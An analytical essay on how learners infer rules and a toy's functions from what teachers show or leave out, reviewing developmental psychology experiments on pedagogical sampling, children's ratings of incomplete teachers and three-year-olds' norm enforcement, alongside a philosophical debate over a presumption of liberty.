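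The age difference bears on where closure rules come from. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains that Nichols thinks people could learn them from how teachers choose what to say, whereas Mikhail treats natural liberty, the tendency to regard an act as permissible unless a rule forbids it, as part of the inborn moral grammar. If natural liberty were the only inborn rule, it would be surprising that permissions lead adults so strongly to the opposite conclusion, and that liberty emerges more clearly with age. Mikhail could reply that both closure rules are inborn and the lesson triggers one or the other, or that the younger children did not fully understand the task. The barn experiments can't rule out these replies, but they show that neither closure rule is fixed.

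### The dispute over a presumption of liberty

Many liberal philosophers hold that people are free by default to do as they like, and that anyone who wants to interfere must justify doing so. Gaus, a leading defender of this presumption of liberty, often relied on a case from Stanley Benn in which Alan is splitting pebbles on a public beach. Alan does not have to justify this to Betty, a passer-by, but she would have to justify handcuffing him to stop him.

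Brennan and Freiman (2024) object in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* that the case has this result only because nothing except Alan's freedom is at stake. In a case where any other moral concern is the only relevant one, there will be a presumption in favour of that concern instead. They also deny that Gaus and Nichols's experiments show that most people share Gaus's intuitions.

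The second objection seems right if the experiments are meant to establish a universal presumption, because the participants' answers changed with the kind of rule they had learned and with the risk of harm. But Gaus and Nichols conclude that people can learn either natural liberty or its denial. They argue separately for natural liberty on the grounds that an open society constantly meets new circumstances, which people can explore more effectively if they don't need permission first. That argument is about which rules a society should adopt, so it gives a newcomer little help in finding out which rules a particular society has.

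The first objection matters for a learner too. Everyone can see that Alan's pebbles are harmless, but a watcher facing a green tile does not know whether freedom is the only thing at stake. A defender of natural liberty could reply that a default is meant to apply only when no competing concern is known. That reply is fair, but it weakens the default, since a learner who knows little about a place may miss concerns that are obvious to everyone else there.

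A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) asks why the default should be liberty rather than peace, stability or justice. The contributor cites Thomas Hobbes, who valued peace above everything and thought that preserving it required obedience to the law, leaving people free where the law was silent. In effect, Hobbes's subjects use natural liberty as a closure rule, although the system exists to preserve peace. A learner can therefore adopt the closure rule without accepting the liberal presumption.

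One reply to all of these critics is that the presumption rests on a difference in what each side can prove, not on the value of liberty. *Liberty, Presumption of*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of libertarianism, makes this argument. There is no limit to the reasons why an act might be wrong, so however many Alan refutes, Betty can always suggest another. But Betty needs to establish only one good reason. The burden of proof should therefore fall on her, because only she can meet it.

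The argument works if an act is free unless there is a sufficient reason against it, but that assumption is close to what the argument is supposed to prove. Under residual prohibition, an act is forbidden unless someone has authorised it. Alan could then meet the burden of proof by producing a single authorisation, whereas Betty would have to show that none exists. According to the entry, a system of prohibitions favours one presumption and a system of permissions favours the other, but neither system logically establishes its presumption.

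### From stated rules to demonstrated acts

The participants in the barn task read their rules. A young mouse could instead watch the older mice go into the red and yellow barns. If he trusted them to obey the rules, he would learn that both barns are permitted, much as the adult participants who read the permissions did. If he then reasoned as those participants did, he would stay out of the green barn. The same reasoning would lead someone watching the woman on the coloured floor to copy her exact steps.

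A demonstrated act is a weaker reason for residual prohibition than a stated permission, though. There would be little point in telling a mouse that he may visit the red barn if he could visit any barn, so the statement suggests that some barns are off limits. But a mouse who walks into the red barn may just want the grain inside. The participants also knew that the book had only two rules, whereas a demonstrator seldom claims to be showing everything that is allowed.

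A demonstrator who only acts also can't give the kind of lesson that led people to infer liberty, because she can't act out a prohibition. A learner who applied residual prohibition to every demonstration would therefore draw the same conclusion about the unshown actions whether a place had two rules or two thousand.

None of the barn experiments described here tested which closure rule people apply to demonstrated acts alone. May notes that Nichols's theory relies mostly on what people tell learners, although people also treat what others do as evidence about how to act. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) comes closer to the question. Participants read a story about littering and judged how likely it was that a norm against it existed. Their estimates rose when they learned that someone had complied with the norm or enforced it, fell when they learned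 of a violation, and rose again if enforcement followed the violation. But participants judged a norm that the researchers had already described to them. They did not have to decide what compliance with one norm implied about all the actions nobody had mentioned.

In the model that best fitted their answers, a norm could influence what people want as well as what they do. If that is right, a dislike of purple and a rule against it are not always competing explanations, because the woman may have come to dislike purple by living under the rule.

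Machines that learn from observed behaviour can make the mistake that residual prohibition encourages. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes a program that observes other agents travelling through a network and infers which places and manoeuvres are prohibited or obligatory. The program identified these norms when every agent obeyed them, but it can also add prohibitions that nobody made. If the only two routes to a place run through prohibited places, no obedient agent ever gets there, so the program marks the destination as prohibited too. The extra prohibition makes no difference while those are the only routes. But if someone opens a permitted third route, the program will still avoid a place that it is free to enter.

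## Do children draw more from a teacher's omission than from a bystander's?

Suppose two children watch an adult pull a tube out of a toy, making it squeak, and leave the rest of the toy alone. One child has just heard her say that she will show how the toy works. The other hears her say to herself that she likes the noise. If children infer nothing from what she didn't show, both should expect the same from the toy's other parts. If they take teaching into account, the first child should expect less, because that child has pedagogical evidence, meaning behaviour that a knowledgeable, helpful demonstrator chose so that the learner would reach the right conclusion.

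Young children can't easily tell a researcher what they expect, so psychologists give them the toy and count the things they try. A child who thinks the toy only squeaks should keep making it squeak and try few other things.

### The squeaking toy

Bonawitz and colleagues tested this prediction of the pedagogical sampling equations with a toy made of coloured plastic pipes. It had four functions, none of them obvious, and its other parts did nothing. A yellow tube squeaked when a child pulled it out of a purple one, a button hidden in one end of a blue tube lit up the other end, a yellow pad played notes, and two black tubes held mirrors that showed a reversed image of the child's face.

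In the first experiment, 85 children aged four to six played with the toy one at a time at a science museum, after one of four introductions. In the first, a lesson, the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works", pulled out the yellow tube, said "This is how my toy works!" and pulled it out again. The second was the same lesson, but the experimenter then said she had to stop because she had forgotten to write something down. In the third, she pretended to be naive. She said that she had just found the toy, pulled the tube as if by accident, acted surprised and did it again. In the fourth, she looked at the toy for about two seconds without touching the tube. She told every child to play and see if they could figure out how the toy worked, and then left them to play.

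A second experiment, with 64 children of the same ages, varied who was taught. In three conditions, the experimenter either taught the child directly, or went to a table about two metres away and taught another child or the watching child's parent. In the fourth, she went the same distance, said to herself "I like to make my toy squeak", and pulled the tube twice.

| What the child saw | Children | Kinds of action tried | Functions found, other than the squeak (out of 3) |
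|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| A lesson | 25 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| A lesson that the teacher had to interrupt | 20 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| A naive adult's accident | 20 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 20 | 6.15 | 1.15 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| A lesson | 16 | 3.13 | 0.50 |
| A lesson to another child | 16 | 3.94 | 0.75 |
| A lesson to the child's parent | 16 | 5.31 | 1.31 |
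| An adult making the toy squeak for herself | 16 | 5.13 | 1.00 |

The interrupted lesson is the closest comparison with the full one, because the two were identical until the experimenter broke off. If a teacher's manner were enough to narrow children's play, or if her enthusiasm fixed their attention on the squeaker, the interruption should have made no difference. On the teaching view, it should matter because it left the lesson unfinished. The naive adult also spoke to the child and made a fuss about the squeak, but she plainly did not know what else the toy could do. Her condition therefore rules out the idea that children keep to whatever an adult shows them with interest.

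Children who saw no demonstration tried about as many things as those who saw the accident, so the lesson seems to have reduced exploration, and the accident does not seem to have increased it. The similarity also suggests that children inferred very little from what the naive adult left out.

Bonawitz and colleagues compared the taught children with the average of the other three groups, and the difference was significant for both measures. But that average hides differences among the three groups. Children whose teacher broke off spent 53% of their playtime on the squeaker, about midway between the taught children (68%) and those who saw the accident (38%). They also played for about a minute longer than the taught children, which gave them more time to try things. In the first 60 seconds, they tried 3.75 kinds of action, compared with 3.16 for the taught children and 4.90 for those who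 saw the accident. The evidence that children make allowances for an interrupted teacher is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages in the table.

### Lessons meant for somebody else

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have argued that signals such as eye contact and a child's own name tell her that an adult is teaching her something. A lesson seems able to narrow a child's play even when the adult doesn't direct those signals at her. During the overheard lesson to another child, nobody looked at or spoke to the watching child, yet she explored nearly as little as if she had been taught directly.

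When the experimenter taught a parent, using the same words at the same distance, the watching child explored widely, so overhearing a lesson does not always limit exploration. Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a young child would expect another child, but not an adult, to share her beliefs about the toy.

The adult who liked the squeak is the bystander in this section's title, and she closely resembles Tim, the imaginary squeaker in the earlier discussion of omissions. Children who watched her tried, on average, two more kinds of action than children she taught. Because she owned the toy and pulled the tube on purpose, this result rules out the idea that children take any deliberate use of an object to show everything it does.

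The experiment can't show that they drew nothing from what she left out, because every group saw a demonstration. Their average of 5.13 is lower than the 6.15 for children in the first experiment who saw no demonstration, but the taught children also tried fewer things in the second experiment than in the first, possibly because the experimenter no longer asked the children to figure out how the toy worked.

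Differences in attention are the main rival explanation for the second experiment's results. An unfamiliar child may be more interesting to watch than one's own parent, and a child who has half ignored a demonstration has no reason to let it limit her play. Bonawitz and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out entirely, but reply that children were equally likely to learn about the squeak from both lessons. That is only a partial answer, since a squeak is hard to miss. The first experiment provides a better one, because the interruption came after the demonstration and so could not have affected how closely children watched it.

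Each experiment addresses a weakness in the other. The interrupted and naive groups may have explored more because a sudden departure or an accident made them curious. But children explored just as widely after watching an adult show a toy to a parent, which is not an unusual event.

### Two-year-olds and children who are seldom taught

Four-year-olds in American cities have had a lot of teaching, at home and often at preschool, and may have learned from it that adults expect them to repeat what they have just seen. Shneidman and colleagues therefore repeated the first experiment with 77 American two-year-olds, using a felt pyramid easier for small hands. A purple tab beeped, a grey one buzzed, and two flaps hid a mirror and an embroidered duck.

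Toddlers who got a lesson about the beeper spent 66% of their playtime on it. The figure was 48% when the experimenter then remembered something she had to write down, and 47% when she pressed the tab as if by accident. The first group also tried fewer kinds of action than any other group, including the 18 toddlers who saw no demonstration.

Shneidman and colleagues considered whether the interruption and the accident had made toddlers more exploratory, either because these events were surprising or because the adult seemed to be exploring too. They rejected this explanation because neither group explored more than the toddlers who saw no demonstration. The reasoning is sound, but the comparison is weaker because the researchers tested the group without a demonstration in 2015, three to five years after the others, and so could not assign children to it at random. They took care to keep the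 procedure the same, and one person, who did not know each child's condition, scored all the recordings.

A second experiment compared 30 children from a large American city with 36 from five Yucatec Mayan villages in south-eastern Mexico, all between two and about three and a half years old. Adults in traditional Mayan communities expect children to learn mainly by watching what goes on around them, and seldom give them explicit lessons. If sensitivity to teaching comes from being taught, the Mayan children should have shown less of it.

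Half the children got a lesson about the beeper. For the rest, the experimenter's phone rang as she was fetching the toy, and she pressed the tab twice during the call without looking at the child. In both places, the taught children spent a larger share of their play on the beeper and tried fewer kinds of action:

| | After a lesson | After the phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Mayan children | 4.2 kinds of action | 5.4 |
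| American children | 2.9 | 5.5 |

The lesson seems to have had a smaller effect on the Mayan children, but with groups of 15 to 19, chance could easily produce a difference that size between the two cultures. The experiment is good evidence that children don't need years of instruction to treat a lesson differently from an adult's idle use of a toy, but it provides little evidence about whether the effect is equally strong everywhere.

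Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation here than in the first experiment, because a ringing phone and one side of a conversation could distract a toddler from the toy. Six Mayan children never worked the beeper, four of them after the phone call, and some of these may not have noticed what the experimenter did with it.

Among the 17 Mayan children who got a lesson, the older half spent 85% of their play on the beeper and the younger half 49%. The correlation between age and share of play spent on the beeper was 0.64 for these children and −0.06 for the American children who got a lesson. Shneidman and colleagues suggest that the Mayan children may have been learning how to interpret lessons, since adults in these communities speak directly to children more often as the children get older.

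The suggestion goes against a general trend for older children to explore more. *Early environments and exploration in the preschool years* (Bass and Bonawitz, 2024) pooled four toy experiments with 278 preschoolers. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older children in that pool tried more features of the toys, and reports the same for virtual toys. However, the children in these studies were mostly older than the Mayan toddlers. There was also a weaker tendency, in both cultures, for older toddlers to spend more of their play on the beeper after the phone call, so part of the change may be that older toddlers find the beeper easier or more fun to operate. Shneidman and colleagues call the result preliminary, which seems right for 17 children.

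They also point out that the result for lessons to parents may hold only in places like the United States, which keep children away from most adult activities. A Mayan child who spends her day among working adults might reasonably think that a lesson for her mother is relevant to her too, but none of these studies tested that.

### A function that the child finds for herself

In these lessons, a teacher chooses which function the child sees and comments on it in a way that marks it as important. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, separated these two actions in a study of 148 Hungarian preschoolers, nearly all of them in groups of 32. Their toy had a squeaking button, a light switch, a string that raised a ladybird inside a tube, and a periscope with a turtle in it.

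Half of the children in the main groups saw the experimenter demonstrate a function. For some, she added "This is how this toy can be played with!", and for the others she broke off, saying she had forgotten to finish something. The other half played with the toy until they found a function themselves. The experimenter then took the toy away and said either "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" or just "Super." She gave the toy back and left the child to play. A further 20 children played without any intervention.

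| | Share of play on the first function | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrates and comments on the toy | 52% | 4.44 | 0.72 |
| Adult demonstrates and breaks off | 29% | 6.16 | 1.34 |
| Child discovers, adult comments on the toy | 53% | 5.75 | 1.09 |
| Child discovers, adult says only "Super" | 43% | 6.09 | 1.03 |

The comment led children to spend more of their time on the function it referred to, whoever had found it. But only the full lesson, with a demonstration and a comment, clearly reduced the number of things they tried. Children who heard the same comment about their own discovery tried slightly fewer kinds of action than those who heard only "Super", but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

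This result is consistent with the teaching view. When a child finds one of the four functions by searching on her own, the teacher didn't choose it, so the child can't infer much from the teacher not showing the others. Learners in Xu and Tenenbaum's word-learning experiments similarly inferred less from which examples were missing when they had picked the examples themselves. Zsoldos and Király conclude more broadly that teaching and exploration complement each other, because children learn from teaching what is worth a closer look and find out how the object works by exploring it.

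The support for either reading is uneven. Zsoldos and Király planned two comparisons for each measure, so they required a p-value below 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05. The comparison of the full lesson with the other three groups met this threshold for kinds of action (p = 0.006) but not for other functions found (p = 0.044). They suggest that strict scoring may be partly responsible, since a child who pushed the squeaker too gently to make a noise got no credit for finding it.

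A further analysis tested whether the effect of the comment depended on who had found the function. It did for the number of functions children found, but for the number of kinds of action they tried, a simpler model fit best, in which the comment reduced exploration somewhat in both settings, from 6.12 kinds of action to 5.09 on average. The experiment therefore does not show that praising a child's own discovery in this way has no effect on her exploration. The discovery groups may also have contained keener explorers to begin with, because the researchers replaced ten children in those groups who would not or could not find a function, but replaced only five in the two demonstration groups for being passive.

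### Questions and other wordings

A teacher can also draw attention to a function by asking about it instead of showing it. In 2018 work by Yu, Landrum and colleagues, a knowledgeable teacher used questions to get children involved with a toy. Zsoldos and Király report that such pedagogical questions passed on what the teacher wanted children to know without inhibiting further exploration. This makes sense if children read omissions as messages. They may take a demonstration with the words "this is how my toy works" as complete, but infer from a question only that there is something to find, not how much.

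In an undergraduate thesis, *Flexible Minds in Context*, Sebree (2026) tested whether a few words are enough to change the inference. At two museums in Oregon, 220 children, most aged three to seven, watched a video in which an adult with a toy light said either "This is how my toy works" or "I wonder how this toy works". The children then clicked through pictures of her turning the light on, either by pressing it or, more surprisingly, by waving a finger above it.

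The wording did not significantly affect how much of their playtime children spent on the action they had seen. But they tried more other things after "I wonder" (0.67 on average) than after "This is how my toy works" (0.38). Nearly all of this difference came from children who had seen the adult wave. Children who had seen her press the light played in much the same way after either wording.

One reading is that a lesson narrows play mainly when it contains a surprise. The squeaking tube in the original study was presumably a surprise as well. But the light did only one thing, and children in every group tried few alternatives, so a lesson had little exploration to suppress. Sebree had expected a weaker effect for this reason. Her experiment also lacked a group that heard neither sentence. "I wonder how this toy works" is close to an invitation to investigate, and it may have widened children's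 play more than "This is how my toy works" narrowed it.

### How well the effect has held up

The original studies had only 16 to 25 children per group, and small studies that reach significance tend to overstate effects. Converting the published test results to standard deviations allows a rough comparison with the larger Hungarian study. Each figure is how much less children explored when they had reason to take the demonstration as complete.

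| Experiment | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found |
|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, first experiment | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Bonawitz and colleagues, second experiment | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Zsoldos and Király | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Each figure is uncertain by 0.4 to 0.5 in either direction. The Hungarian estimates are slightly lower, as one would expect. The comparison for functions found missed its threshold, but its effect was about four fifths as large as in the original first experiment, so it is better read as an imprecise confirmation than as a failure. The Hungarian study is the most independent of these tests, because Hyowon Gweon and Laura Schulz co-wrote both the original study and the one with toddlers.

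An online version worked less well, and did not prompt children to reason about teaching as the team that ran it had expected. Colantonio and colleagues describe the task in their analysis of children's play. 114 children aged three to eight watched videos of two teachers with two virtual toys, then clicked on the toys to see what they did. One teacher said "I'm going to show you how my toy works", and the other set off a function by accident.

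The failure has several possible explanations. Every child saw both teachers, so the first toy may have affected what she expected of the second. Clicking on a picture is also easier than working out how a pipe or a flap moves, so a child may click on a part even if she doubts that it does anything. Children may also not regard a recorded stranger as teaching them. The failure doesn't overturn the results from physical toys, but it means that the words of a lesson are not always enough to make children draw more from what a demonstrator leaves out.

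Together, the experiments with physical toys make it likely that children of about two to six draw more from a teacher's omission than from a bystander's. The size of the difference and the number of settings in which it appears are much less certain. Even the taught children did not act as though they were sure they had seen everything. In the original first experiment, they tried four kinds of action on average and spent about a third of their time on something other than the squeaker. This behavior is closer to the moderate belief that one or two rounds of the pedagogical sampling equations would produce than to the near certainty that many rounds would produce.

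### Children as judges of their teachers

A learner who relies on a teacher's omissions needs to notice when a teacher is unreliable. In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) asked six- and seven-year-olds to rate a puppet who taught another puppet about a toy. The teacher always demonstrated one function. For some children the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more. Children rated the teacher lower when it left out the other three, although it had done and said the same things.

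In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy, and six-year-olds played with it. They explored it more widely if the teacher had left out functions of the previous toy. This is some of the best evidence that children's play after a lesson reflects an inference about the teacher. The second demonstration was the same for everyone, so neither its manner nor any surprise in it can explain the difference. The children differed in how far they could assume that the teacher would show everything worth showing.

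Younger children find it harder to fault such a teacher. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba had children watch two puppets teach Elmo. One puppet showed the only function of its toy, and the other showed one of its toy's four functions. The children, who had already seen how many functions each toy had, rated each teacher from 0 to 20.

| Age | Which teacher they saw first | Rating of the complete teacher | Rating of the incomplete teacher |
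|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Complete | 14.75 | 7.93 |
| 6–7 | Incomplete | 15.86 | 8.57 |
| 5 | Complete | 16.28 | 10.31 |
| 5 | Incomplete | 14.97 | 15.88 |
| 4 | Complete | 17.63 | 11.56 |
| 4 | Incomplete | 16.81 | 15.00 |

The 28 older children marked down the incomplete teacher whether they saw that teacher first or second. Most of those who explained their ratings mentioned the missing functions, as in "he only showed him one thing but there were four things". The 64 younger children marked down the incomplete teacher only if they had seen the complete teacher first. A separate group of 12 gave an average rating of only 9.58 to a first teacher who called a ball a cup, so the younger children were not simply generous to whoever came first.

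Two further experiments narrow down what the younger children were missing. In one, 18 four- and five-year-olds first saw and rated a teacher who named objects correctly, but this did not help them fault the incomplete teacher afterwards. In the other, 32 four-year-olds watched both toy lessons and then said which teacher did the better job, and 23 chose the one who gave the complete lesson. Gweon and Asaba conclude that, without prompting, young children have trouble thinking of what the teacher could have shown. They compare this with children's trouble rejecting "some" when "all" is true, which also lessens when children have recently heard "all" used in a relevant way.

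Many of the younger children could not use the scale reliably. The researchers excluded 34 of them, about a third of those they tested, for failing to rate a teacher who gave wrong names below one who gave right ones. The effect of order remained when they included these children. They found no gradual improvement between four and five, and the older children's success in both orders appears rather suddenly at six. Gweon and Asaba suggest that starting school may teach children that a good lesson is a complete one, but they had no information about the children's schooling.

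Two-year-olds already explore less after a lesson, but children don't reliably fault an incomplete lesson without help until about six. Between those ages, a child may conclude that a toy does only one thing because her teacher showed only one, yet see nothing wrong with such a lesson when she knows the toy does more.

Children can be fairer to teachers than these ratings suggest. Gweon and Asaba cite *Didn't know, or didn't show?* (Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon, 2017) as evidence that four- to six-year-olds excuse a teacher for leaving out functions he did not know about. Children made the same allowance for the naive adult with the squeaking toy. However, the children in the 2017 study had already rated a teacher who knew all the functions and showed them, so they may have needed that example before they could tell ignorance from a poor lesson.

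## Do learners conclude "it does nothing" or "it is not allowed"?

After a lesson, children might explore less of a toy because they conclude that the parts they weren't shown do nothing, are less fun or are off limits. To tell these conclusions apart, researchers need a situation in which each would lead to different behaviour.

### What the teacher ratings show

The main argument that learners conclude "it does nothing" is that six- and seven-year-olds gave lower ratings to a puppet teacher who left out three of a toy's four functions. Shneidman and colleagues read this as a sign that children take a lesson as evidence about what the toy does rather than how they ought to play with it. If the lesson had been about the proper way to play, leaving out the extra functions would hardly have mattered, because a teacher doesn't need to mention improper uses.

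The reasons these children gave Gweon and Asaba support this, since they were mostly about the missing functions. The teacher had also promised to show "how it works", which is a promise about the toy.

But the ratings don't fully separate the two conclusions. Before rating the teacher, the children had watched an adult discover all four functions without anyone objecting. As far as they knew, the three functions the teacher left out were all allowed. A child who thought the lesson was about what the pupil may do could therefore also have faulted the teacher for omitting them. A better test would use a function that works but that the toy's owner has forbidden. If children still marked down a teacher for leaving that one out, they would have to be thinking about what the toy does.

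The argument is also weaker for four- and five-year-olds, who faulted an incomplete lesson only after seeing a complete one. None of these studies collected ratings from two-year-olds.

Two further details of the first experiment with the squeaking toy suggest that the taught children probably doubted that the other parts worked, rather than thinking they were forbidden to touch them. The children were invited to figure out how the toy worked, which came close to permission to try everything, yet the lesson still narrowed their play. The taught children also still tried several kinds of action, which would be surprising if they thought the rest of the toy was off limits. However, a child could also take "play" to mean playing in the way she had just seen.

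### Three-year-olds who correct a puppet

The evidence that children infer norms comes from a different measure. A child watches an adult do something, then watches a puppet do it another way, and the researchers record whether she objects. If she does, she is holding the puppet to the adult's way, not just choosing it for herself.

*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) reports an experiment with 64 German three-year-olds. In one of its four tasks, an adult put a block on a board and pushed it into a gutter with a suction cup. The child then had a turn. Finally, a puppet called Max, who had been "asleep" during the demonstration, tipped the board so the block slid into the gutter. Nobody said there was a right way to do it.

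For half the children, the adult used the child's name, made eye contact and performed the action for the child. For the rest, he was a stranger working at a nearby table who did it for himself. In both groups, he handled the objects as if he knew them well for some children and seemed to be improvising for others. The table gives the number of children who protested in at least one task.

| | Adult seems to know the objects | Adult seems to be making it up |
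|---|---|---|
| Adult addresses the child | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Stranger acts for himself | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know the objects, and in 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. Whether he was teaching made no detectable difference to how often they protested.

These children can't have been objecting that Max's method did nothing, at least in the block task, because they had just seen the block land in the gutter. They might have preferred the adult's method. Schmidt and colleagues reply that a preference would have been equally strong however the adult behaved. That isn't convincing, since a confident adult can make an action look more attractive, and children did copy the confident adult more fully. More usefully, the difference in protest remained in the tasks where the child had copied the action completely.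 In those tasks, children protested 70% of the time after the confident adult and 42% after the improvising one, so they weren't just defending what they had done themselves.

### One action with a piece of rubbish

An adult who knows the objects well may be following an established practice, so a child could reasonably suspect a rule. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments that tried to remove this cue, each with 48 three-year-olds in three groups. In the first, a woman rummaged in her bag, took out an object and something to use as a tool, laughed in surprise, and did something arbitrary with them. In the second, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, and she might pull a piece of bark towards her with a hooked branch. Max then got the same or nearly the same result by another method, such as laying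 the branch on top of the bark and dragging it.

The woman either acted for the child's benefit, acted deliberately but for herself, or acted by accident and said "Oops!" The figures are the average number of tasks, out of four, in which children protested at what Max did.

| | Shown to the child | Done deliberately for herself | Done by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from her own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
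| Junk from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who readily see a social norm where there is none. The accidents are an important comparison because the children might just have been in the habit of correcting Max. He had made mistakes in a warm-up game, and the researchers had kept only children who corrected or helped him. Children acting out of habit would have corrected him after an accident too.

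However, the protest rates are low. With the junk, children objected in fewer than a quarter of tasks even when the woman had shown them the action. The researchers suggest that some may have been too shy to speak, but others may have seen nothing wrong. "Protest" also covered a broad range of remarks, including "You should not do it this way!", "You can slide it like this!" and telling the experimenter that Max did it differently. A child could make either of the last two remarks while thinking both methods acceptable. The experiments therefore show that some three-year-olds infer a norm from a single deliberate act, but not that most do.

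Children do not infer a rule from every deliberate act. Schmidt and colleagues limit their conclusion to arbitrary actions with no obvious purpose beyond the action itself. When someone walks across a floor to reach a yellow tile, the purpose is plain, so a child has less reason to infer a rule about the route.

### Whether the demonstrator has to mean to teach

Csibra and Gergely also argue that signals such as eye contact lead a child to treat what she sees as general knowledge rather than one person's behaviour on one occasion. But in the 2011 study, children protested about as often after watching a stranger act for himself as after a lesson, so they don't need such signals to infer a norm. The demonstrator has to act on purpose, as the accidents show, but she doesn't have to intend to teach.

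Teaching may still affect how much children protest. The 2016 experiments had 16 children in each group and could easily have missed an effect. In the first, children protested between 0.29 and 1.75 times as much after the woman acted for herself as after she addressed the child (95% interval). The 2011 comparison, with 32 children on each side, is more precise, but teaching could still have raised or lowered the average by about two thirds of a protest.

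In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) tested whether demonstrating an action for children affects how long they keep protesting when others do it differently. Forty-eight three-year-olds watched an adult perform a new action, either for them or for herself. Five puppets then took turns, all doing it in the same way as each other but differently from the adult. Each puppet therefore gave the child more evidence that the adult's way was not a rule everyone followed.

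The two groups protested about equally at the first puppet. With the second, children who had been taught made more protests that invoked a norm, such as "You should not do this!", averaging 0.42 over two tasks against 0.13 for the other group. Milder protests, such as "Take the thing!", were about equally common in both groups (0.58 and 0.54). The groups did not differ significantly from the third puppet on.

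A child who weighs evidence could behave like this. Suppose a lesson leaves her with odds of 8 to 1 that there is a rule, and watching an adult who is not teaching leaves her with 3 to 1. Each puppet that ignores the rule divides the odds by 4, and she objects whenever a rule seems more likely than not. She will object to the first puppet in either case. When the second one acts, the odds are 2 to 1 after the lesson but 3 to 4 otherwise, so she will object only if she was taught. She will not object to the third puppet in either case. Teaching can therefore strengthen a child's belief in a rule without being necessary for it.

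The evidence for this is thin. If the groups were the same size, the difference at the second puppet is about ten protests against three. Butler and colleagues had predicted a difference at that puppet, so chance is a less likely explanation than if they had looked for a difference at any of the five. The adult also named the action in both groups ("Now I'm daxing"). A name suggests an established activity, so the experiment doesn't show how children respond to an action without such a hint.

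Teaching seems to strengthen factual beliefs in the same way. Butler and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Butler and Ellen Markman in which preschoolers learned what a new object did, then received identical-looking objects that didn't work. Most children at first expected these to work too, whether or not they had been taught, but the taught children kept trying longer. So greater persistence after a lesson isn't evidence that the lesson conveyed a norm.

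The conditions that narrow children's play are better evidence of what they infer. Three-year-olds enforced an adult's way of doing things on puppets about as readily when the adult was acting for himself as when he was teaching. But children explored the squeaking toy much more widely after watching an adult use it for her own pleasure than after a lesson. If a similar norm had kept the taught children from exploring, watching the adult squeak the toy for herself should have limited children's play almost as much. This suggests that the taught children had mostly drawn a conclusion about what the toy does, rather than what they were allowed to do with it. The comparison is indirect, because the children with the squeaking toy were older, and the adult's remark that she liked the noise presented the squeak as her own taste.

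### What the objection forbids

Even a child who tells Max "It does not go like this!" may not think he has done something forbidden, because the rules of a game also define what counts as playing it. Someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess properly, but nobody minds if she is only putting the pieces away. Rakoczy and Schmidt, in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, review experiments in which young children object when a puppet says it is joining a game and then breaks its rules, but not when the puppet does the same thing outside the game.

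A norm that a child infers from a demonstration may therefore apply only within that activity. A watcher who decides that the woman's route is the way to cross the coloured floor has not learned whether he may step on purple to pick up a dropped glove. In the 2011 and 2016 experiments, nobody named a game and Max never said he was joining one, so any child who thought he was playing it wrongly had to infer for herself that there was a game.

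Children sometimes copy useless steps, a habit known as overimitation. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it may tap it too, although the tap does nothing. Rakoczy and Schmidt say that researchers first thought children copied such steps because they misunderstood cause and effect, but that later work suggests many children know the step is useless and copy it because they think it is part of an activity with rules. Butler and colleagues mention another explanation, that children copy to be like the adult or get along with her. Only the explanation based on rules gives a child a reason to reject other ways of opening the box.

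Even then, a required step doesn't rule out everything else. A child who thinks the tap is required should object to someone who opens the box without it, but she has no reason to object to someone who taps the box, opens it and then spins it round. In all three puppet studies, the puppets replaced the adult's method with another, whereas a child with a new toy can press the beeper and then press everything else. To conclude that the other parts are forbidden, she would need to believe that she may do only what the adult did, and none of these experiments tested for that belief.

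### An experiment that would separate the conclusions

A direct test could use a toy with two buttons. An adult presses the first, either as a lesson or for her own amusement, and never touches the second. A puppet then presses the first button and, without being asked, the second as well. For half the children the second button plays a tune, and for the other half nothing happens. The three conclusions predict different reactions:

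| What the child concluded about the second button | If it plays a tune | If nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | She is surprised, and then tries it herself | She is not surprised, and may tell the puppet that it doesn't work |
| It is less fun | She shows little surprise and may change her mind | She shows little interest |
| It is not allowed | She objects and leaves it alone | She objects anyway |

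The puppet repeats what the adult did and adds to it, so any objection would have to be to the addition. Children from about age four could also say whether the button does anything and, separately, whether it is okay to press it. The words "okay" and "not okay" worked well enough with four- to six-year-olds for Stegall and colleagues to find differences between kinds of rule.

When a button does nothing, a child's response would still be ambiguous, because telling the puppet that the button doesn't work can sound like a protest. A 2012 experiment that Rakoczy and Schmidt describe suggests a way to distinguish practical advice from protest. Three-year-olds corrected puppets for using an ineffective method regardless of which group the puppets belonged to, but they criticised members of their own group more for breaking the rules of a game. If children objected more when the puppet was from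 their own group, they would probably be enforcing a convention rather than giving practical advice.

The latest toy experiments, by Zsoldos and Király (2025) and Sebree (2026), don't compare these two conclusions, and their results fit either one. Even the sentence the Hungarian children heard, "This is how this toy can be played with!", could describe what the toy does or what a child may do with it.

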